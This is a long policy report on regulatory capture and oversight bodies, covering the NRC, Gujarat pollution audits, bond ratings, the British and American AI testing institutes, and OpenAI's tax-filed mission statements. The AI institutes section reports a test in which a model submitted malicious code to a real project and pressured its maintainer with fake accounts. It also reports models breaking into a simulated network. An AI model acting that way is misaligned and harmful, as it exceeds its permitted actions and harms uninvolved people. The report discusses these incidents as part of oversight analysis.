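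The other reading is that an elected legislature corrected a regulator that had become too cautious. The ADVANCE Act passed with large majorities from both parties. Refusing or delaying a safe reactor can also do harm, for example if a utility burns coal or gas instead. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, had urged the NRC to take such harm into account. The NRC had already adopted the principle that a rule's burden should be in proportion to the risk it removes. But an agency that is blamed for accidents and gets no credit for clean electricity may well impose more burden than the risk justifies.

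The order's main evidence of excessive caution is that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, while only two new ones have entered commercial operation since. This comparison does not show how much of the decline was due to regulation, because reactors are also expensive to build, and a dozen existing plants closed as the industry struggled to compete with cheap gas. A better argument would identify particular rules that cost a lot and prevent little harm.

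The change could still reflect capture even though elected politicians made it, since an industry can capture a law as well as an agency. But the three-part test requires evidence that the industry acted. The executives' presence at the signing ceremony is evidence that the industry liked the order, but not that it brought the order about. Records of who drafted section 501 and who lobbied for it would be better evidence.

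The Act looks more like correction than capture, because Congress considered broader language but removed it and kept the safety standard. It is harder to argue that the order reflects what Congress wanted. The order seems to have moved the NRC's stated purpose toward a different sponsor, a president who wants four times as much nuclear power, and that is purpose drift whether or not the industry caused it.

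The NRC's practice is harder to judge. It finished one licence renewal, for the Robinson plant, in less than a year, a record for a plant that had already renewed once. That speed could mean that reviewers had stopped asking pointless questions or that they had stopped asking important ones. An independent expert who reads the same application can sometimes tell which, but under the November rule the advisory committee would no longer see licence renewals automatically.

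## Two tests of who pays: pollution auditors in Gujarat and bond ratings in the 1970s

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mission statement, deadlines and senior staff all changed within about a year and a half, so any change in its decisions could have several causes. Most histories of oversight bodies have the same problem. Underwriters Laboratories came to depend on manufacturers' fees during decades when electrical products, the company's size and its staff were also changing, and there was no second laboratory for comparison that tested the same products but kept its original funders.

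The invented Scaffold Council provided a comparison for the Ladder Council. Real comparisons of this kind are rare, but two studies come close. In one, researchers changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid at a random group of factories, then compared those factories with the others. The other study used a four-year period when one credit rating agency had started charging the companies it rated and another had not.

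### Auditors whom the factories chose

Gujarat is one of India's fastest-growing industrial states and has some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 the state's High Court set up a system of outside audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state pollution board. The board could fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

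Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an audit system with many safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state pollution board could strike them off for false reports. The reports were still not believable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to act on and gave most of them only a formal review. Industry then asked the court to scrap the audits because the board was ignoring them, but lost.

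### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the board on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that seemed to need this kind of audit. They put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. Because they chose at random, the two groups should have differed only by chance in everything else, including how dirty the plants were. The new rules had four parts:

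- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

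Toward the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that remained under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution. The table combines their estimates for all the pollutants.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
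| According to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports. They closed the gap for air pollutants, but about 11 points of it remained for water pollutants.

The false readings also tended to fall just below the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of auditors' readings under the old rules were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19 per cent of readings in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Their findings ruled out the possibility that plants were saving money by cleaning up just enough to comply. They also ruled out the possibility that industry had persuaded the government to set the limit at a level plants already met, which would be a form of regulatory capture. Auditors had apparently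 picked numbers that were legal without looking suspiciously good.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules. More honest auditors signing up for the new scheme therefore does not fully explain the results. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they did it more honestly when the plant could not dismiss them and somebody might check.

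About 30 per cent of plants submitted no report in a given year. The share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for the kinds of plants that did not report barely changed the main result. A smaller weakness is that the engineers did not choose plants under the old rules entirely at random, but gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new rules. The true rate of false reports across the whole market may therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 29 per cent.

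### Whether the air and water got cleaner

The researchers also measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and these varied enormously from plant to plant. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants that discharge without further treatment, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

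Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits how the board punished offenders. When it acted on a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent when it acted on a reading under one and a half times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from an honest report.

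The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of it, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. The researchers think the extreme readings are genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, though their data on clean-up costs are incomplete.

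### The trouble with a package

The experiment shows that the four changes together worked, but not how much each contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test them separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If the state had set up the central pool but let plants keep choosing their auditors, a lenient auditor would still have attracted more work. If it had assigned auditors without checking their work, they could have collected the higher fee without visiting the plants, or taken bribes from them.

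There is some evidence about the effects of the reform's separate parts. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. But these plants had already reported more pollution than the others in the first year, so the bonus cannot explain the whole difference. Auditors whom the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that somebody might check there too. This suggests that fear of exposure makes auditors more accurate even when the plant still pays them.

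So the experiment leaves open whether the payer or the checking mattered more. A reformer who copied only the central pool would be relying on an untested reform. The researchers also raised the pool's money for the study. A permanent pool would probably need a levy on the plants, which could then lobby over its size and who runs it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has a version of this arrangement, though the companies it inspects control its budget. Two years is also too short to tell whether the engineers would eventually start taking bribes themselves, as Duflo and colleagues admit they might.

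### When Standard and Poor's began charging issuers

The change in who paid for bond ratings was simpler, but it was not randomly assigned. Rating agencies judge how likely a company that sells bonds, called an issuer, is to repay them, and a better rating lets the issuer borrow at a lower interest rate. For decades investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. The agencies then began charging issuers, possibly because photocopiers let investors share manuals without paying. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard and Poor's (S&P) in July 1974.

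Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between those dates to compare S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's way of charging did not change in 1974, and any difference between the two agencies' ratings of the same bond cannot be due to the bond itself. Comparing only S&P's own ratings before and after July 1974 would be misleading, because there was a recession in 1973 and 1974 and companies may have become riskier or safer.

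Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The numbers in the next table are invented. Each category on the rating scale counts as one point, and a higher number means a safer bond.

| Average rating (invented) | Before July 1974 | After July 1974 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 5.80 | 5.90 | +0.10 |
| Moody's | 6.00 | 5.90 | −0.10 |
| S&P minus Moody's | −0.20 | 0.00 | **+0.20** |

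S&P's average rose by only 0.10, but Moody's average fell by 0.10, which suggests that the later bonds were a little riskier. If S&P's average had fallen by the same amount, it would have been 5.70. It was 5.90, so the estimated effect of the switch is 0.20.

The calculation assumes that the gap between the agencies would have stayed the same if S&P had kept charging investors, which nobody can observe directly. Random selection made a similar assumption much safer in Gujarat.

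The bond study covered corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the difference disappeared once issuers paid both agencies. In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise cut the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving a typical issuer in the sample $51,000 a year in 1974, or about $222,000 in 2010 money.

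S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because the bond was likely to bring in a large fee or because its credit quality was low. This pattern is better evidence than the average rise in ratings, because a general shift in mood at S&P or a new method of analysis would probably have affected the other bonds too.

### Other explanations for the higher ratings

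The Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, which made investors more worried about credit and may have made the agencies more cautious. If S&P had reacted more strongly than Moody's and then relaxed, its ratings would have caught up with Moody's even without the new fees.

A change in regulation is a more serious rival explanation. In June 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, tied the amount of capital that brokers had to hold to the ratings of their bonds. At first only ratings from three recognised agencies, including Moody's and S&P, counted. From then on issuers needed a rating from one of the three, however good or bad its work was. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, compared bonds that Moody's rated in the 42 months before the rule with those it rated in the 42 months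 after. Among bonds with the same rating, the later ones were 2.8 percentage points more likely to default by the end of 1987, a large difference given that only about 2 per cent of all the bonds rated before the rule defaulted.

Moody's had been charging issuers throughout those years, so its ratings apparently became more generous with no change of payer. This does not overturn the S&P result, because the gap between the two agencies would not have moved if the rule made both equally generous. But S&P started out stricter and had more room to loosen, so the rule could have affected its ratings more. The rule came only about eleven months after S&P began charging issuers, and most of the bonds in the "after" period date from after the rule. S&P's ratings from those eleven months would be the most useful to examine closely.

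Behr and colleagues found no sign that Moody's ratings had become less reliable between July 1974 and May 1975, and concluded that the rule mattered more than the new fees. That is convincing for Moody's, but Moody's fees had not changed, so their test provides little evidence about how S&P treated its own new customers. The result does help Jiang and colleagues, because it suggests that Moody's was still a steady benchmark just after S&P's switch.

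Another objection is that the new fees did raise the ratings, but that the higher ratings were justified. An issuer that pays an agency may also tell it more, including things that investors do not know. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, published in 2014, found that when agencies paid by issuers gave the more optimistic rating, the company tended to be more profitable later. Their ratings also came to predict default better and earlier, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. On this reading, S&P had been too harsh before 1974 because it lacked information.

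The low-quality bonds fit either explanation, since their issuers most want a favour and private information might also help most in rating them. The 2014 study compared agencies with each other, while Behr and colleagues compared Moody's with its own past, so both can be right. S&P may have improved relative to Moody's while ratings in general were getting worse. Jiang and colleagues established that S&P's ratings moved toward what its new customers wanted. The default records can be interpreted in more than one way, so it is still unclear whether the old ratings or the new ones were more accurate.

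### How far reputation protects a rating

A bond rating, like a safety mark, is worth little to the company that pays for it once outsiders stop trusting it. Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, used about 2,000 rating changes to test whether the need to keep that trust restrains the agencies. If agencies were holding back bad news to please issuers, bond prices should often have reacted to the news long before the downgrade. Covitz and Harrison concluded that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest. In Penn State's account of a later study by some of its own researchers, one of them, Sam Bonsall, says that agencies act responsibly "because they have a reputation to maintain".

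This argument is reasonable, but it concerns downgrades, and S&P's change appeared in the first rating a bond receives. Reputation also protects some ratings better than others. Behr and colleagues found that defaults rose more among small companies after 1975. They suggest that the collapse of a little-known company embarrasses an agency less than that of a famous one. In Gujarat, hardly anybody outside the board would have noticed a false reading, and auditors risked little by submitting one.

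Investors are not necessarily the ideal payers, since they too are sponsors with their own interests. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want high yields but face rules that make low-rated bonds expensive to hold, so they benefit from generous ratings.

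### From reports to purposes

The studies are strong evidence that the terms of payment can change what auditors and rating agencies report, although Gujarat tested payment only along with other reforms. The stated purposes didn't have to change for this to happen. Gujarat's auditors had the same legal duty at every plant, and S&P was still telling investors how likely a company was to repay.

The new rules affected auditors' reports from the first season, while the same firms went on filing false readings elsewhere. This fits dependence on a funder much better than cultural capture, because a firm that had come to share the factories' outlook would presumably have taken it to every plant. The quick change also suggests that some apparent drift may be easy to reverse, at least when a checker has not yet hired its staff or built its business around one sponsor.

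The experiment lasted two years and the bond sample covered eight, so neither study shows whether an organisation's purpose changes over decades. Both studies also measured how accurately fixed questions were answered. The High Court's scheme specified which pollutants auditors had to measure, and every bond needed a rating on the same scale. The tobacco companies' research council chose its own questions, and repeating its grantees' experiments would not have exposed a bias in that choice. Anyone who proposes a central pool for auditors of AI companies would also have to decide who chooses the questions.

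Testing purpose drift itself would take a larger version of the bond study, with dozens of bodies that changed their main payer in different years, similar bodies that did not, and records of what each one chose to examine for at least a decade before and after the change.

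## The British and American government AI institutes, 2023 to 2026

Britain and the United States both set up institutes in 2023 to test advanced AI models. In a typical test, researchers ask a model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets. Each institute gets its money, leaders and instructions from its government, so an AI company cannot dismiss it as a factory in Gujarat could dismiss its auditor. But neither institute is a regulator, and both depend on AI companies to voluntarily give them access to unreleased models.

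### Britain moves from promoting AI to testing it

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that people can use for many tasks. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave the taskforce's aims as national capability and "broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". The money was for computing infrastructure and public services. Safety was part of the plan, largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they didn't trust.

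The emphasis soon changed. In June the government appointed a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, as chair and said that the Taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research" (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). By October it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was warning that models with expert skill in software or biology could increase the risk of attacks.

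In November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), two of the Taskforce's other jobs, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities, would stay with civil servants in the science and technology department. This resembles the split of the American nuclear agency in 1974, except that the same ministers still ran both halves. The government promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" but acknowledged that they would depend on access to the companies' systems. Companies had pledged that access to the Taskforce, but the government still had to seek it for the institute. The institute would not declare any system safe or decide whether a company could release it.

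So the first change in the British body's purpose was away from promoting the industry. A history that starts in November 2023 would leave this out and make the next change look like the start of a decline.

### The renaming of February 2025

Labour won the 2024 election, and on 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead focus on the most serious risks, such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. The last row of the table comes from the institute's current official page, the UK government's *AI Security Institute*.

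| Date | British body | Stated purpose | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | National capability and "broad adoption" of safe models | |
| June 2023 | The same | To "lead vital AI safety research" while seizing AI's opportunities | Adds safety research |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | To "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI" | Drops adoption and national capability as tasks |
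| February 2025 | AI Security Institute | To study "serious AI risks with security implications" | Drops "Safety" and bias, adds a crime team |
| November 2026 | AI Security Institute | To "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" | Mentions security only in the name |

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". He added in a written statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". The 2023 paper does not fully support this. It listed societal impacts among the institute's four priorities for early tests, with "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination as examples. Kyle may have described the researchers' daily work correctly, but he dropped part of their official remit. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute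 becomes AI Security Institute* objected that the government had earlier promised to tackle such harms through the institute.

Others worried about what would replace the old remit. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the dangers of using AI in defence, but she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would clear systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". On the day of the renaming, Kyle also announced an agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to explore how AI could improve public services. A different government unit negotiated the agreement, but a minister who hopes to run public services on Claude has a reason to dislike a damning report on it.

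In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy feared that the institute would study only people who misuse AI, and not systems that malfunction by themselves. It compared this to worrying about who the pilot is while ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. This concern was partly answered ten days later, when Kyle said in a written statement that the institute would also be critical to understanding risks "from the models themselves".

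### What the British institute did afterwards

The fear about malfunctioning systems has not come true. The AI Security Institute lists research on whether models behave as intended (alignment), how people can keep control of models that do not, and how society can withstand AI's wider effects. Its examples do not include bias. Kyle was therefore mostly right that the work on dangerous models would continue, and his critics were right that bias would no longer be a focus.

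Two evaluations from late 2026 better show whether the institute protects the companies that give it access. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test that went wrong in July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. It then replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

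On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. It also said that a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start and that nobody was defending the network.

These reports disclose bad news about the institute's sponsors, and the October one also embarrassed the institute itself, but they are incomplete evidence of independence. OpenAI had already given both models its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, so the December result agreed with the company's own judgement. Published reports also can't show what the institute agreed to leave out. The most useful evidence would be drafts from before and after companies commented on them.

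The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In 2023 the government promised to keep funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. Its budget is fairly secure compared with those of the bodies in earlier sections, though ministers can withdraw it.

Its closeness to industry comes more from people than from money. Hogarth still chairs it, one research director came from Google DeepMind, and the vice-chair once led OpenAI's governance team. As with nuclear inspectors, these backgrounds may make the staff more sympathetic to the companies but also better at judging their products.

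In July 2026 a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office together with AI strategy and the job of getting the civil service to use AI. The move put both testing and promotion closer to the prime minister, but it did not create a new conflict, because the two had already shared a department. The October and December reports, which came after the move, show no obvious softening.

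### How the American wording changed

The American institute, which President Biden's administration set up as the AI Safety Institute, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the Commerce Department. In May 2024, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out the institute's founding principles that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that AI safety depends on science.

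Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for the center, none of which mentions safety. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* reported that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

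| Date | Name | Words added | Words dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI Safety Institute | "Advance the science of AI safety" | |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation"; "demonstrable risks"; "U.S. dominance of international AI standards" | "safety" |
| Autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | "SI" | "AI" |

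One of the tasks from 2025 is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is the clearest move toward the industry's interests in either country, because the body that tests AI products is now also meant to help protect their makers from foreign rules. The limit to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, is more defensible, because a small office has to choose what to work on and a risk that nobody can demonstrate is hard to test. However, the limit could exclude a danger that researchers expect from the next generation of models but can't yet produce in the laboratory.

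People disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Carvao (2025) saw a move from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the body's primary role as "more or less the same", since it would still test models and work with companies on voluntary standards. The founding vision had also already promised to "facilitate safe and responsible AI innovation". But the emphasis continued to shift, and in March 2026 NIST (2026) presented five focus areas for CAISI, beginning with "the diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". The United States was now adding adoption, which Britain had removed from its own institute's duties in 2023.

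The related consortium changed in the same direction. NIST founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium to help develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI, and more than 280 organisations joined. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and announced that it would concentrate on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption" and promote American-made AI. Its task groups look less promotional than the announcement. One will work on risks and impacts, another on misinformation and flawed reasoning in AI models, and NIST is restarting a third on chemical and biological security.

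Outsiders cannot compare how the consortium worked before and after the change. FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Members won't provide that information, because their new agreement limits their public statements about the consortium to one prescribed paragraph, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

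### What the American institute did before and after

In the first year after the renaming, CAISI's work changed much less than the wording of its purpose. Its funding stayed at $10 million a year from fiscal year 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Some of its best-known technical staff stayed, including Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI.

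The institute also gained access to more companies' models. It had signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets researchers see what a model can do when safeguards don't make it refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

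NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the president's AI plan, but did not explain which terms had changed. Comparing the old and new agreements would show whether companies had gained more control over what CAISI could publish. If they had, that would be good evidence that CAISI had moved toward them.

The institute seems to have changed what it publishes after it was renamed. Under Biden, it published a test of an American model that it had run jointly with the British institute before the model's release. Since the renaming, most of the assessments of named models that NIST has listed have been of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's. This was in line with Lutnick's instruction to CAISI to assess "adversary AI systems". It also suited American companies, whose own results stayed private while the government described their competitors'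 weaknesses. NIST's lists are too incomplete to show the full balance between assessments of American and Chinese models.

| | Before June 2025 | June 2025 to May 2026 | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million, plus a loan |
| Agreements with companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two, renegotiated, and three more | No new ones announced by NIST in its recent news |
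| Public assessments of models | Include an American model before release | Mostly Chinese models | Officials ordered a halt |

The British institute is far larger than its American counterpart, CAISI. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at about a sixth, because it counted half of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. By Transformer's count, the British institute also has more than three times the staff. Size probably affects what the tests achieve. In the documents published with their mid-2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none.

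### The White House takes control of releases

The American institute's position changed more in 2026 than when it was renamed. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down the announcement of the three new agreements within a week of publishing it. Reuters could not get an explanation (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026).

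By June, Anthropic's Mythos models had shown that AI could carry out serious cyberattacks, and the president had signed an executive order on testing powerful models. That month, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had wanted the May announcement removed while they completed the order. After it was signed, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models privately.

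On 12 June the American government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled them for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Previously, companies could ignore CAISI's findings. Now the government could keep a model off the market, but CAISI had little part in the decision. Transformer found that CAISI had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before the order, and that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among senior officials, advisers and business leaders.

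The new process is also harder to examine. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it. CAISI's director resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has run the centre since. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's successor to report informally to one of its offices.

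The Associated Press also overstated slightly when it wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre's website lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and by December NIST was also asking for comments on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. But public assessments of individual models, the part of the centre's work that lets outsiders check a company's claims, have mostly disappeared.

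### Whether companies caused the changes

Ministers and officials announced all the renamings and clearly made the decisions, but it is unclear whether companies asked for them. In Britain, Anthropic's chief executive supplied a friendly quotation for the February 2025 press release. The quotation shows approval, and perhaps good relations with the minister's office, but it does not show that Anthropic wanted bias removed from the institute's remit. No company is on record as having asked for that change.

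The American wording of 2025 is closer to what an industry would request, particularly the task of resisting foreign regulation. But it also suited a president who wanted American companies to beat Chinese ones. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group's account by MacKenzie, credits industry groups, along with lawmakers and the public, with helping the institute's core mission survive. Companies may have wanted both continued testing and a friendlier mandate. Drafts of Lutnick's statement and records of who met his staff that spring would help settle this.

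The best evidence is from June 2026, and it mostly suggests that the industry had not captured American policy on testing, because companies gained little from it. OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's power while security officials were restricting it. OpenAI may have been acting in its own interest, since a company has less to fear from a small civilian office with no power over releases than from officials who can impose export controls. Anthropic lost sales of its two best models.

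The boundary between industry and government is blurred, though. Trump's first AI adviser, David Sacks, was a venture capitalist who warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. Officials like Sacks may bring about cultural capture even if no company planned it. On the public record, neither institute's renaming meets the three-part test, and the secrecy of 2026 looks like control by a government with its own aims.

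### Security as a shield

A more favourable reading of the renamings is that the word "security" protected the tests from political attack. The Center for AI Policy noticed that, for some people, "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, which was a highly partisan issue. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" in the same paragraph in which he kept the evaluations. A minister who distrusts research on bias may still fund research on nerve agents, so the new name might have saved work that the old one would have endangered.

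This explanation fits what happened in the first year after each renaming. The British institute kept studying loss of control over AI, which has little to do with ordinary crime. CAISI kept its budget and added companies. The explanation is hard to prove, because nobody knows whether either government would have closed an institute with "Safety" in its name.

The American events of 2026 also show a drawback of treating testing as national security. It gave security officials a stronger claim to control the tests, and they had reasons to keep the results secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that this approach overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Treating the tests as national security may have kept them from being abolished, but then put them under the control of people who did not want the public to read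 the results. Britain has avoided this so far, though its institute also works closely with the security services.

### When voters change the sponsor

An election can replace a government sponsor's leaders and aims in a day, whereas gradual drift assumes a sponsor whose interests stay roughly the same while a body grows more dependent on it. CAISI received new instructions from a different administration less than five months after the inauguration, rather than slowly coming to share the Biden administration's view of AI. This is closer to obedience than to drift. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new mission is hard to call drift for the same reason, because an elected government is entitled to change its agencies' priorities.

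Party explains only some of these changes, however. The largest British change, from promoting AI to testing it, happened under one Conservative government. A Labour government and a Republican one then removed "Safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other. They shared little ideology, but both wanted investment from AI companies and feared falling behind other countries. One may also have imitated the other. In 2026, after models had become more dangerous, the American institute lost much of its public role under the same president who had renamed it.

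Changes of party can also hide slow drift. Suppose each new government moves an institute three steps toward or away from the industry, depending on its party, while companies pull it half a step closer every year. Comparing one government with the next would reveal mostly the party swings. The companies' pull would be clear only to someone comparing two governments of the same party. If those were eight years apart, the pull would amount to four steps. The institutes are three years old, so nobody can make that comparison yet.

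In June 2026, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Later presidents would then need Congress to abolish it or rewrite its duties, and there would be a public record of who proposed and voted for any change to its purpose. A president could still choose its director and discourage publication, as the White House did in 2026.

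## OpenAI's statement of purpose in its tax filings

Most American charities must describe their mission to the tax authorities every year in a public filing called Form 990. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its forms for 2016 to 2024 contain nine annual statements of its purpose, a better record than any other body in this report has left.

OpenAI's nonprofit took on an oversight role in 2019, when it set up a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and was supposed to keep it working for the public. OpenAI's filing for 2022 describes the company and its affiliates as "legally bound to pursue the Organization's mission".

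The board came to depend on the company, which itself came to depend on investors. Donors gave the nonprofit $49.9 million in 2018 and $1,611 in 2022, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. The nonprofit had 113 employees in 2018 and one in 2024. Historians would call this layering, because the company grew alongside the nonprofit and took over most of its work without abolishing it.

### The wording, year by year

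The table tracks the mission statement across the tax forms. The wording for some years comes from sites that republish tax data, such as Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* and Intellispect.

| Tax year | Openness and community | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Yes | Yes | "help the world build safe AI technology" |
| 2017 | Yes | Yes | Same |
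| 2018 | No | Yes | Same |
| 2019 | No | Yes | Same |
| 2020 | No | Yes | Same |
| 2021 | No | Yes | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022 | No | Yes | Same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No | Yes | Same as 2022 |
| 2024 | No | No | None |

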